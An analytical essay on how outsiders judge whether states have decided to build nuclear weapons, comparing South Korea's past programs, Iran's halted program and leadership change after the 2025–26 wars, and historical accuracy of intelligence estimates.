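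A government in that position would probably issue the same denial even if it were false, but the small scale of the experiments supports it. By the inspectors' measure, a first weapon would need about 125,000 times as much highly enriched uranium as the scientists produced in 2000. No known program connected the two experiments, and the institute had a history of acting independently. The CIA had described South Korea's research agencies in the 1970s as "operating essentially as unguided rockets", and found that the strongest pressure to shorten the time to a bomb came from the nuclear researchers.

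The experiments still had some value to a hedger. In 1978 the CIA listed what South Korea did with its trained nuclear researchers among the decisions that would affect how quickly it could build a bomb later. Scientists who know how to separate plutonium are part of a weapons option even if the cabinet doesn't know they have practiced. But the experiments don't show that any leader had chosen to keep such an option.

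In November 2004 the IAEA's secretariat called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of "serious concern", but accepted that the experiments had produced only tiny amounts of material. The agency's board made no formal finding of noncompliance and did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department, later argued that political considerations had dominated the board's decision. Secretly enriching uranium to 77 percent would have looked far more sinister in a country whose government the board distrusted, so the board's leniency seems to have rested partly on a judgment about South Korea's intent, which the agency's inspectors had no means of assessing.

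### An argument in the open

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has since developed missiles to carry such weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the threat grew worse, South Korea might build its own weapons or ask the United States to station some there. The leader of his party and the mayor of Seoul made similar arguments in the following weeks. In April Yoon and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July an American submarine that carries nuclear missiles docked at Busan.

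Like Park in 1975, Yoon named a condition under which South Korea might build nuclear weapons, and got a stronger American commitment. He may have meant the remark as a threat, a forecast or a way of starting a negotiation. He made it publicly at a policy briefing, and no laboratory is known to have acted on it.

Opinion polls have become part of the evidence about South Korea's intentions, although their results depend on the question. Nearly 77 percent of respondents in one survey believed in the "necessity" of developing a domestic weapons program, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). In a 2021 survey that Kwanghoon Han cites, 60.1 percent favored South Korea developing nuclear weapons. As reported, neither question included the possible consequences, which could include sanctions, a rupture with Washington and the loss of uranium for the country's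 reactors. Respondents who think a weapon is necessary in principle could still reject it if it meant accepting those consequences.

The polls may nevertheless have had official consequences. The US Department of Energy put South Korea on its list of "sensitive countries", which it uses partly to watch for foreign weapons work. A person with knowledge of the decision told the Washington Times (2025) that the listing was due to South Korean officials' statements about nuclear weapons and a poll showing 71 percent support for building a deterrent. This person did not believe there were "any signs yet of a program being launched", but another source told the newspaper of serious concerns about secret work. If the first account is right, Washington treated the polling as a reason to watch South Korea's government. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*,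 written before the 2024 American election, put public support at 60 to 70 percent and reported no indication that the government was considering weapons.

The dispute over plants that make fissile material has also reopened. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines, promised to work on ways to obtain fuel for them, and supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Washington made this support subject to American law and the existing nuclear cooperation agreement, which restricted both activities. The fact sheet did not commit to a plant or set a date for one.

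South Korea has a large reactor industry and a reasonable civil case for making its own fuel. But the politicians who call for "nuclear latency" want a weapons option, and Levite and Dalton report that some former officials have joined them. As with the French plant in 1975, some backers of a South Korean enrichment plant would want fuel and others a weapons option, but this time the second group has said so in advance.

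Some South Koreans say the country could make a testable device in six to nine months, according to Burr. That would put it at or just short of the threshold. The estimate seems optimistic for a country without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, since it would have to separate plutonium from spent fuel before it could build a device.

### How the signs compare

The table sets the five usual signs against the most likely state of the leaders' intentions in each period.

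| Period | What leaders had probably decided | Signs present | Signs absent or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | To develop weapons in secret, perhaps without deciding to produce them | Secrecy, military control, warhead design, Park's statements | Surplus material |
| 1977–80 | To keep some options open | Military work on missiles and explosives, public talk of a bomb | Surplus material, warhead design |
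| 1982 and 2000 | Nothing that is known | Unreported experiments | Surplus material, military control, warhead design, leaders' statements |
| Since 2023 | Not to build for now, with disagreement about keeping an option | Leaders' statements, planned military use of reactors in submarines | Surplus separated plutonium or enriched uranium, proven secrecy, warhead design |

Only the first period contains a hidden decision that outsiders could have found, and they found it. They did so within months if the program began with Park's authorization in late 1974, or after more than two years if it began with the lone physicist in 1972. This counts against any claim that searching for hidden decisions is always misguided. The embassy's reference to the "initial phases" of a program was close to the truth and more careful than much of what Washington wrote afterwards.

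South Korea never had surplus fissile material, the sign of weapons intent that outsiders can measure best. It had a warhead team but no plutonium, whereas Japan accumulated tonnes of plutonium with no known warhead team. Ranking the two countries' weapons intent by their stockpiles would have put them in the wrong order. Treaty membership was no better a guide in 1975. Leaders' public statements were also a poor guide, since they were strongest in 1977 and 2023, when there was no known warhead work.

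Warhead design work was the best evidence for distinguishing South Korea's active weapons program from the later period when it kept the option open. The work was under way in 1975, and by 1978 the CIA could say that it had found no trace of it. The design work showed that Park had ordered weapons development, but not whether he would have ordered the weapons themselves. American officials were also unusually well placed to detect it because South Korea was an ally, American universities had trained many of its nuclear scientists, and American companies had supplied most of its reactors.

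## Iran: a halted program, an open option and a change of leader

Iran has been harder for American analysts to judge than South Korea, a U.S. ally. The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Iran since 1980, so its analysts have depended on intercepted conversations, secret sources and inspectors' reports. They still concluded that Iran's leaders had ordered a halt to an organized weapons program in 2003 and had not ordered it to resume by the spring of 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants that June and began a larger war in February 2026.

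### The program before 2003

In its final assessment of 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had once had an organization suited to weapons work and had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It judged that some activities continued afterwards but found no credible sign of any after 2009. It thought the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills.

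Israel later obtained much more detailed evidence. In early 2018 its agents took a large collection of papers and discs from a warehouse in Tehran, and in April Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them on television. The collection concerns the Amad Plan, which the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran from about 1999. Its planners wanted five warheads, each with a yield of about 10 kilotons, that would fit on a ballistic missile. They also looked for a place to test one underground. Israel let a group from Harvard's Belfer Center see part of the collection in 2019, and the group concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided to manufacture nuclear weapons.

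If that is right, Iran met this account's definition of a decision to build. The project had a target number of weapons and an organization responsible for producing them, which is more than anyone has shown for Park Chung-hee's program in South Korea. There is less public evidence about who ordered the program to begin. American agencies say Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, suspended it in 2003, so he had power over it by then, but that does not prove that he started it.

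The papers in the archive fit what the IAEA had already pieced together from other sources, and few specialists doubt that the project existed. Caution is still warranted because Israel chose which papers to show, and Netanyahu was then urging President Trump to abandon the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Trump did eight days after the broadcast. Iran called the papers fakes. The serious dispute is over what the end of the project meant.

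### From "determined" to "has not decided"

In the 2005 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies jointly judged with high confidence that Iran was "determined" to develop nuclear weapons despite the treaties it had signed and the pressure it faced, though they did not think it was immovable. They later said that Iran had stopped its weapons work about two years before that estimate.

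The 2007 estimate reversed much of this. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at a minimum keeping the option open. They also wrote that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons."

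The agencies defined the "program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret work on converting and enriching uranium. That definition left out the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, so Iran could halt the program while Natanz grew. Squassoni (2007) observed in *Understanding the NIE* that many readers nonetheless concluded from the halt that Iran no longer wanted a weapon. They were making the two-hypothesis mistake in reverse, assuming that if Iran was not building a bomb, it must have given up on getting one.

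Between the 2005 and 2007 estimates, the agencies gained new information but also changed how they reasoned. Squassoni notes that critics accused the analysts of assuming in 2005 that Iran intended to build a weapon, and that in 2007 the agencies stated that they had not started from that assumption. The Americans who once estimated Soviet intentions had rarely checked their own assumptions in this way. Squassoni remained sceptical of any judgment about intent, because very few people in a country with a secret program know its plans. She also pointed out that the agencies took Iran's acceptance of wider inspections and its suspension of enrichment in 2003 as signs that it responded to pressure, but did not mention that Iran had reversed both in 2006.

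The agencies largely reaffirmed their view in 2010. In January 2012 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was keeping the option open and developing capabilities that would help it produce weapons if it chose to. He added, "We do not know, however, if Iran will eventually decide to build nuclear weapons." A month later a *New York Times* article, excerpted in Common Dreams' *US Spies See No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons Program* (2012), reported that this was still the consensus of all sixteen agencies. Some officials thought Iran was enriching uranium to sow doubt among its neighbors and gain influence. Kenneth Brill, a former head of the government's counterproliferation center, said, "I think the Iranians want the capability, but not a stockpile."

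By October 2024 Israel had killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Iran had twice attacked Israel directly without much success. These setbacks might have pushed Khamenei toward a bomb. But the office of the director of national intelligence said that he "has not made a decision to resume the nuclear weapons program", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, and William Burns, the CIA director, said he had seen no evidence that Khamenei had reversed his 2003 decision to suspend it. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the new director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program. She also said that a decades-old taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding, which had probably emboldened those in Iran who wanted them.

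| Date | What the agencies judged | Confidence they stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Iran is determined to develop nuclear weapons | High |
| 2007 | Iran halted its weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| 2007 | Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| 2007 | Iran is at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |
| 2007 | Whether Iran currently intends to develop weapons | "We do not know" |
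| January 2012 | Iran is keeping the option open; whether it will decide to build is unknown | None |
| October 2024 | Khamenei has not decided to resume the program | None |
| March 2025 | Iran is not building a weapon; Khamenei has not authorized it | None |

In 2005 the agencies described Iran as determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they said they did not know whether it intended to. In 2012 Clapper treated the question as a mystery, since it depended on a choice that Iran's leaders might make later. The 2024 and 2025 statements were about whether Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had authorized a weapons program.

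An agency can responsibly say that a leader has given no order, rather than that it doesn't know, only if it would probably have noticed the order. The Americans did not publish their reasons, but they evidently had good sources. They had intercepted conversations among senior Iranians, and in 2026 their intelligence helped Israel find and kill Khamenei, although finding a leader is easier than learning what he has privately decided.

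### The case that Iran meant to build

Israeli officials, and many others, thought the American agencies were waiting for a document that might never exist. Their first argument was that in the halt Khamenei had closed an office and dispersed its staff, but the program had gone on. In some of the archive's papers from the autumn of 2003, Iranian officials discuss doing part of the remaining work openly, as civil research, and hiding the rest. Fakhrizadeh kept much of his team together in a series of new organizations and remained in charge until his assassination in 2020.

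The papers show that Iran preserved its expertise on purpose, but not that it kept producing a weapon. A government that had suspended a program and wanted to be able to revive it would also have kept the team employed, much as South Korea moved its warhead designers to conventional explosives. The IAEA found that activity after 2003 was scattered, with none known after 2009, which suggests that Iran kept the option at a low level. The dispersal argument is still a good reason not to call Iran an abstainer.

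Iran's uranium enrichment gave Israel a second argument. According to the IAEA, Iran planned in December 2024 to raise its output of 60 percent uranium from 4.7 kilograms a month to more than 34 (Shorouk News, *أمين المجلس الأعلى للأمن القومي الإيراني ينفي زيادة المواد المخصبة*). Inspectors assume that one bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran would have needed about nine months to produce that much at the old rate and between five and six weeks at the new one. Its stock eventually passed 440 kilograms, according to Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026), which by the same measure would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

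Ali Akbar Ahmadian, then secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the same month that nuclear doctrine had not changed and that reports of a growing uranium stockpile were "baseless". *Iran's nuclear doctrine has not changed, declares security chief*, the Tehran Times report of his remarks, also mentions that Tehran had decided to step up enrichment. His denial about the stockpile was evidently untrue, which is a reason to discount his word on doctrine, though he may have been telling the truth about it.

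No reactor in Iran needed 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but Iran's leaders could use it to frighten other governments without building a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces how Iran tried to use its threshold position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Iran visibly improved its ability to make weapons-grade uranium, and its officials publicly praised the power this gave them. Salehi made his remark about having made all the parts of the car during these months. Until about April 2024, the strategy seems to have helped dissuade the United States from responding more strongly, but later it made Iran less safe. To use the stockpile as a threat, Iran also had to let outsiders see it, which a government rushing to finish a weapon would have avoided.

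Weaponization work is stronger evidence. In the summer of 2024, a report to Congress by the American agencies omitted their usual sentence that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device. Israel Hayom's *Iran preparing for rapid nuclear weapon development* (2025) describes a February 2025 *New York Times* report that Iranian scientists were looking for a shortcut that would let them turn the uranium into a crude bomb within months if Iran's leaders decided to produce one. Israeli officials went further and argued before the June attack that Iran had already advanced toward a weapon, but Israel has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this.

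The American and Israeli governments may have been looking at much the same facts. Scientists can shorten the time needed to build a bomb without an order to build one, and perhaps without the supreme leader knowing all the details. The Americans reported the research and the absence of an order as separate facts. For the Israelis, who would be the most likely target, the research alone may have been enough reason to act. That reason is defensible, but the research does not establish that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

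The strongest evidence against a hidden decision is how long Iran waited. It first enriched uranium to 60 percent in 2021, and for at least two years before the attack it could have produced enough weapons-grade material for a bomb within weeks. Leaders who had already decided to build one would have gained nothing obvious by leaving their most valuable material in known places under threat of attack. They might have been waiting for better air defenses or a more reliable warhead design, but undecided leaders would have waited even without such a reason.

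### The religious ruling

Iranian officials have long cited a fatwa, or religious ruling, by Khamenei as proof that Iran had decided never to build nuclear weapons. They presented it at an IAEA meeting in August 2005 as a ban on producing, stockpiling or using them, according to Israel National News' *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* If Khamenei meant it, Iran was a settled abstainer as long as he lived.

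Reporters disagree on when Khamenei issued his ruling on nuclear weapons. Ynet, an Israeli news site, dates it to the 1990s, the Tehran Times to the early 2000s, and Lebanon24 to 2005. If the ruling dates from the 1990s, it was in force while Iran ran the Amad Plan, so either it did not cover development or officials ignored it. If it came after the halt, it may have been a religious justification for a decision he had already made for other reasons. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026) argues that Khamenei only ever banned the use of such weapons and that Iran's diplomats falsely presented this as a ban on the bomb.

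An analyst can learn very little from the ruling as a public statement. A concealed builder would find it at least as useful as an abstainer would, and a hedger would find it the most useful, since it allows a large nuclear program while disowning the last step. Khamenei's private behavior matters more. Many American officials came to think that his hesitation was genuine, according to Mint's *US-Iran war*, which paraphrases a *New York Times* article of July 2026. The Jerusalem Post retold the same article and called his hesitation a "facade". The apparent evidence can thus depend heavily on the wording of a secondhand report.

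Iranians who want a bomb also treated the ruling as an obstacle. In April 2025 Ali Larijani, an adviser to Khamenei, warned that an American or Israeli attack could force Iran to build nuclear weapons despite it. Since Khamenei's death, members of parliament and generals have discussed how the ruling might change. Some of this may be posturing for foreign governments. But people seldom campaign to remove a rule that constrains nobody, which suggests that the ruling had some force inside the state, at least as a statement of what the leader would not approve.

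However, the ruling depended on Khamenei alone. Brigadier General Mohammad Jafar Asadi, deputy commander of Iran's central military headquarters, said in November 2026 that religious rulings on making nuclear bombs could change with circumstances, though only qualified jurists could decide this. Even if Khamenei's ruling was sincere, and so good evidence of his own intention, it was poor evidence of his successor's.

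### Two wars and a new leader

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and nine days later American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. When reporters reminded Trump that Gabbard had told the Senate Iran was not building a weapon, he said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to having one. He announced that the strikes had destroyed the plants, but early American assessments put the delay to Iran's program at only a few months, according to Lebanon24's *أكثر ميلاً للقنبلة من والده.. تقرير يكشف توجه مجتبى خامنئي النووي*. The Americans did not strike an underground complex they call Pickaxe Mountain, whose halls lie too deep for their conventional bombs.

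On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again, and an Israeli strike on Khamenei's compound killed him that day. In early March, Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment Iran regime change was unlikely* (2026) reported that American leaders gave differing reasons for the war. Some said it was necessary to set back Iran's nuclear weapons program, and others said it preempted a ballistic missile attack.

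The Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the supreme leader, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba despite opposition from President Masoud Pezeshkian and several other senior officials and clerics. According to Ynet's *Iran's 'Game of Thrones'*, which summarizes a *New York Times* account, anger at Trump and Netanyahu led members of the Assembly to insist on a hard line. They cared more about choosing a son who could avenge his father's death than about finding a leader who could get Iran out of the crisis.

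Mojtaba Khamenei did not mention the nuclear program in his first statement. American officials admitted they knew little about whether he would build a bomb, according to a report carried by ArcaMax, a syndication site. They worried about his close ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers to the supreme leader. Some of its members had argued for building a weapon. American intelligence agencies had long judged that his father meant to stay at the threshold of having a bomb and avoid the consequences and risks of going further.

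The fighting stopped in April, and on June 18 the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would "not acquire or develop nuclear weapons". The new leader said he had approved the memorandum but did not agree with it "as a matter of principle", according to Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says*. He may have objected to the nuclear promise, to some other clause or to dealing with Washington at all. By late July the war had resumed, and Ariel Levite called the memorandum effectively dead in an article excerpted in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026).

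### What American agencies think Mojtaba Khamenei wants

On July 24, 2026, Julian Barnes of the *New York Times* reported that American agencies believed Mojtaba Khamenei to be "far more interested than his father" in a nuclear weapon. The article relied on officials the agencies had briefed. Newspapers in several countries repeated its claim within days, but their stories are not independent confirmation.

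Near the end of the Biden administration, American agencies thought that Iran was considering a crude device, too cumbersome to launch easily on a missile. According to the officials, the new leader sees little use in one and wants a thermonuclear warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Such a warhead gets much of its power from fusion and is far harder to build, and Iran has never tested even a simple bomb. If the report is right, the weapon he wants could take Iran longer to build than a crude device would have taken.

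The officials also gave reasons for doubt. Most of their information on his views came from public statements and from conversations intercepted before the war. Since then he has been in hiding with serious injuries and has communicated little. Gulf News reports that the new assessment reinterpreted earlier material rather than drawing on new intelligence. The agencies knew little in March but had apparently reached a much firmer view by July, mostly by rereading what they already had. They could still be right, since remarks he made as the supreme leader's son deserve closer attention now that he is supreme leader. But analysts rereading his old conversations during a war against him may find them more threatening than they did before.

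It is also unclear how much his wishes count. American agencies believed in May that he was helping to shape war strategy but were unsure how much authority he had, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US intelligence sees Iran's new supreme leader influencing war strategy* (2026). In July they still thought he lacked his father's standing, according to NDTV's *Mojtaba "More Interested" In Developing Nuclear Weapons Than His Father*. Isfahani writes that nobody has independently verified a photograph, recording or video of him since February. On October 31 the leader's website published what it said was his directive to his military chiefs to answer threats with "no geographical limit". Isfahani takes this as the end of Iran's self-imposed 2,000-kilometer limit on missile range and expects a bomb to follow. He concedes that nobody can confirm more than that the message went out in the leader's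 name.

The agencies believed Iran had made no significant move to restart its nuclear program, but it had moved at least some centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain. American officials thought Iran was protecting the machines from bombing for the time being, although it could later use them to resume enrichment. The agencies were reporting a preference held by a leader of uncertain authority, but no order and no renewed weapons work.

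### An open argument in Tehran

On the day the missile directive appeared, Mohsen Rezaei, who now held Ahmadian's old post, said on state television that Iran had not decided to change its nuclear doctrine. Anadolu, the Turkish agency credited in UA.News' *Iran has not changed nuclear doctrine*, quotes him as telling the Iranian news agency Tasnim much the same. Yeni Şafak's *Iran says no official decision made to change nuclear doctrine* has a fuller version, in which he said that "no official decision has been made" by the government or his council. He said the calls for change came from the public and lawmakers, who were angry that attacks had hit plants under IAEA inspection and camera surveillance.

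In 2024 Ahmadian had said that doctrine had not changed, citing the leader's religious ruling. Rezaei said only that no official decision had been made so far, and he did not mention a ruling. Reuters' account of his remarks, carried in Sky News Arabia's *رضائي*, adds that Iran was debating whether to keep its ban on nuclear weapons if fighting resumed. Rezaei may have been describing a plan, predicting an argument or threatening Washington, whose latest letter he had just received.

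In September, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, a member of parliament, called for nuclear weapons tests as soon as possible, and thirty-two former officials demanded that Iran leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at once. By October, lawmakers had signed ten proposals for withdrawal. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, lists these demands in an article summarized in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم*. He writes that the taboo on openly advocating a bomb is collapsing, but that the demands don't mean Iran has decided to build one. He opposes building one because Iran could become more exposed to attack before it had a credible deterrent.

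On November 12 the Assembly of Experts called a revision of defense doctrine an inevitable necessity and urged the state to consider leaving the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iran's Assembly of Experts* (2026). The Assembly appoints and supervises the supreme leader, so its statement matters more than a speech in parliament, but it only asked others to decide. An analysis in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*, notes that Mojtaba Khamenei has the last word and has not said whether his father's position stands. It also reports that the state has organized night rallies at which speakers present a nuclear deterrent as a popular demand. These rallies are poor evidence of public opinion, but they show that some officials now want the subject discussed.

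Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, has described the division most clearly. In November he told a state newspaper that changing the doctrine had supporters and opponents, each with arguments, and that Russia and China opposed it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine*. At a conference in Doha on December 5, he said the religious ruling "belonged to the late supreme leader" and whether to change doctrine was now "a legitimate question", according to The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026). He also said nothing had changed yet and Iran was not considering withdrawing from the treaty, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026).

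Araghchi had reasons to say all this whether or not it was true. Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restart talks, and Iran could ask for more if it had not ruled out building a bomb. But the public record does suggest a divided leadership. The Assembly of Experts has just asked the government to consider withdrawal, the foreign minister says the government is not considering it, and the one man who could settle the matter says nothing. Even a well-placed informant in Tehran that December might have had no decision to report.

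### Did force act on a decision that did not exist?

Iran had probably not decided to build a nuclear weapon by June 2025. Three months earlier, American intelligence agencies had said that Khamenei had not made that decision. Rafael Grossi later said that the IAEA had no information at the time about a systematic weapons program. Israel said that it knew of steps toward a weapon, and some Iranian scientists were very likely working on a faster way to build one, but nobody has made public an order to build or a production plan from after 2003. Such evidence could be in Israeli files, but the public case that Iran had decided to build is weak.

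But the attackers could have a reason to strike even if Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Iran had decided to acquire a stockpile with no civil use and to keep the people who knew how to turn it into bombs. A government might strike because it feared what Iran could do in a few weeks, though critics could still dispute whether that was wise. Trump's argument that Iran was very close to a weapon was largely about capability, but officials switched between that claim and the claim that Iran had chosen to build a bomb. The difference matters because an agreement that limits enrichment can address Iran's capability, but would look useless if Iran had already chosen to build a bomb.

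The case that Iran had decided to build a weapon was even weaker in February 2026. Its enrichment plants were damaged, and no public evidence suggested that Khamenei had changed his mind after the first strikes. His death removed a leader whom American officials had for years described as reluctant to build one.

### Did it help produce one?

As of early December 2026, Iran is not known to have decided to build a weapon, so we cannot yet say that the attacks led to such a decision. The evidence on whether they made one more likely is better for some claims than for others.

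The firmest link between the attacks and Iran's interest in a weapon is that the attacks changed who decides. Israel killed a leader whom many American officials believed to be hesitant, and Iran replaced him with one whom American agencies think is keener. The intelligence comes from conversations recorded before the war, so it cannot show that the war changed Mojtaba Khamenei's mind. If the agencies read those conversations correctly, he already wanted a weapon when he had no power to order one. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reported as a finding that his father's killing had intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. Mint and NDTV, working from the same *New York Times* article, present this only as an "if", which is all that the evidence described there would support.

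Ali Khamenei was 86 and would have needed a successor soon anyway. His son might have won in peacetime, but the reported opposition to him suggests he might also have lost. The account of an angry Assembly is the main reason to think the war affected the choice.

The attacks also strengthened the argument for a bomb. Iranian officials who had said that only a nuclear weapon would deter Israel and the United States could now point to two wars. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials and experts thought American pressure had strengthened the hard-liners at the expense of the moderates. The debate over a bomb is older than the attacks, though Araghchi, who has an interest in blaming them, says outright that they caused it. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, another adviser to Ali Khamenei, said that Iran was not developing a weapon but would change its doctrine if its existence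 were threatened, part of a shift described in Magzter's *Iran Examines the Nuclear Option*. A Canadian firm's poll that spring found that almost 70 percent of Iranians favored building nuclear weapons. The attacks probably accelerated a debate that had begun by the time Israel and Iran first exchanged direct fire in April 2024.

Iran has also had several chances to carry out its conditional threats. In late 2024 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if European governments restored UN sanctions. They did so in September 2025, and Iran is still a member. Larijani had said that an attack could force Iran to build a weapon, and Kharrazi's condition, a threat to Iran's existence, was arguably met when foreign bombs killed its head of state. Eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran is not known to have decided to build one.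 Either these officials were bluffing or making predictions rather than threats, or Iran has been unable to act, or it has acted in secret.

The last possibility is harder to exclude than it was in 2024. Iran has barred the IAEA from inspecting its nuclear sites since the attacks, and outsiders are unsure of the state of its enriched uranium. In Bateman and Acton's *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (June 2026), James Acton said that the stockpile was intact in tunnels too deep to reach, and gave even odds of an Iranian weapon within three years. His estimate is informed conjecture about a choice that Iran's leaders may not have made. Any claim that Iran would have stayed at the threshold if nobody had attacked it is also conjecture.

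The strikes may also have reduced the risk of a weapon. American officials said in July that the strikes had frozen the program's progress, and a leader without working enrichment plants has fewer options. But if Iran had begun repairs at once, the setback might have been only about six months, according to the American assessments. So short a delay would be of little use if the strikes also left Iran with a leader more willing to build one.

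An Iranian bomb test a few years from now would not show that the attackers were right about June 2025. Historians would need to find an order to build that was given before the first strike. An order dated after February 28, 2026, would be evidence for the opposite view, that the war had turned an undecided state into a builder, though they would still have to ask whether Mojtaba Khamenei would have given the order without the war.

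## How well outsiders have judged intent, and what they can ask instead

Historians can compare many Cold War estimates of other countries' nuclear programs with those countries' own records, because several governments have released what their intelligence agencies wrote. They can't yet do this for American and Israeli estimates of Iran. The Cold War estimates were more accurate than the disputes over Iran and Iraq suggest, but the agencies were better at judging what a state could build than what its leaders wanted.

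### Checking estimates against the archives

Alex Bollfrass collected American, British and German estimates, some of them declassified at his request. In Good Authority, he calculates that British and American estimates were correct "well over 90 percent of the time", while continental European services were wrong half the time. He also finds that since the 1960s, agencies have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have exaggerated it. On that evidence, the false American claims about Iraq in 2003 were an exception.

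This is a strong record, but Bollfrass did not explain in that short article what he counted as correct, and an agency could score well by tracking reactors accurately while knowing little about leaders' plans. He found that agencies did worse on large, complex programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem. They did better where IAEA inspections were strict. Even inspectors who only check the accounts at declared sites make secret work harder to hide. His wider study, *The Half-Lives of Others*, adds that countries that openly debate their nuclear options are hard to assess, and South Korea and Iran are both now holding such debates.

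Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, describes his method more fully. He took American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. He included only complete analyses of how close the country was to nuclear weapons, issued by an agency or government office for senior officials' internal use. This excluded routine reports on single events, as well as public statements, which officials might have shaped to support a policy. He compared each assessment with what historians now know about the program and judged it accurate, too high or too low. He explains these verdicts in prose, so readers can disagree with particular ones.

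India and Argentina looked similar from outside. Both were interested in "peaceful" nuclear explosions, rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, and had a regional rival, but only India built weapons. Bollfrass found that clear overestimates were a minority and that intelligence agencies usually described current capabilities correctly. Analysts admitted not knowing something about intent far more often than about capability, and more raw intelligence on intent did not reliably help them.

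The British judged Argentina's intentions well without knowing the most suspicious fact about its nuclear program, that the country had been secretly pursuing uranium enrichment since 1978. In May 1979 they saw no evidence that its government intended to start a weapons program, and in 1980 they noted that powerful people in the regime opposed formally renouncing the option. Bollfrass considers both judgments accurate. The Americans may also have missed the enrichment plant. A former Argentine official claimed that his colleagues camouflaged the site and gave the American embassy's nuclear attaché a sham tour, although the CIA said in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981.

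If the British had found the secret enrichment plant in Argentina, then run by a military junta, they might well have changed a correct estimate into a wrong one. Many scholars have since taken the plant as proof that Argentina wanted a bomb. Bollfrass thinks it was more likely a nationalist reaction to American policy, and that the fuel was probably meant for naval reactors. When the CIA examined Argentina closely in 1985, it could not say whether the program had a weapons purpose because it lacked evidence of what the leaders intended. Bollfrass says there was probably little such evidence to find.

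### Why other scholars found overprediction

According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery saw the missing Iraqi weapons as part of a decades-old pattern of exaggerating nuclear threats. Scholars who share this view often blame intelligence agencies' focus on capability, which led analysts to predict that a country would build a bomb because it could. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict weapons programs, describes a more mixed record, with some programs overestimated and others underestimated.

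These findings are easier to reconcile if we look at when the agencies wrote their estimates. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Most looked ten years ahead. He compared them with a scholarly data set of which states had pursued nuclear weapons and found nearly 80 percent correct. The table uses figures from the paper's online appendix, and the last two rows are calculated from his percentages.

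| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of proliferation | 32 | 51 |
| Share of these that were correct | 44% | 84% |
| Predictions of restraint | 11 | 105 |
| Share of these that were correct | 64% | 88% |
| Errors that exaggerated proliferation | 18 | 8 |
| Errors that missed it | 4 | 13 |

The agencies overpredicted proliferation at first, as their critics say, and then tended to miss it, as Bollfrass found. In the 1950s, 18 of the 22 errors were false alarms. From 1960 on, 13 of the 21 errors were failures to predict proliferation. American analysts wrongly attributed weapons intentions to Japan, Canada, Sweden, West Germany and three other countries at least twice each in the 1950s, then assessed all seven much more accurately in the 1960s.

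Miller also calculated Brier scores, which measure how far a forecaster's stated probabilities were from what happened. If an analyst gives an event a 75 percent chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.75 squared, or about 0.56. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always says fifty-fifty averages 0.25. For countries that the agencies had chosen as intelligence targets, the estimates of 1957 and 1958 averaged 0.52, about twice the fifty-fifty score. Those of 1960 to 1966 averaged 0.065.

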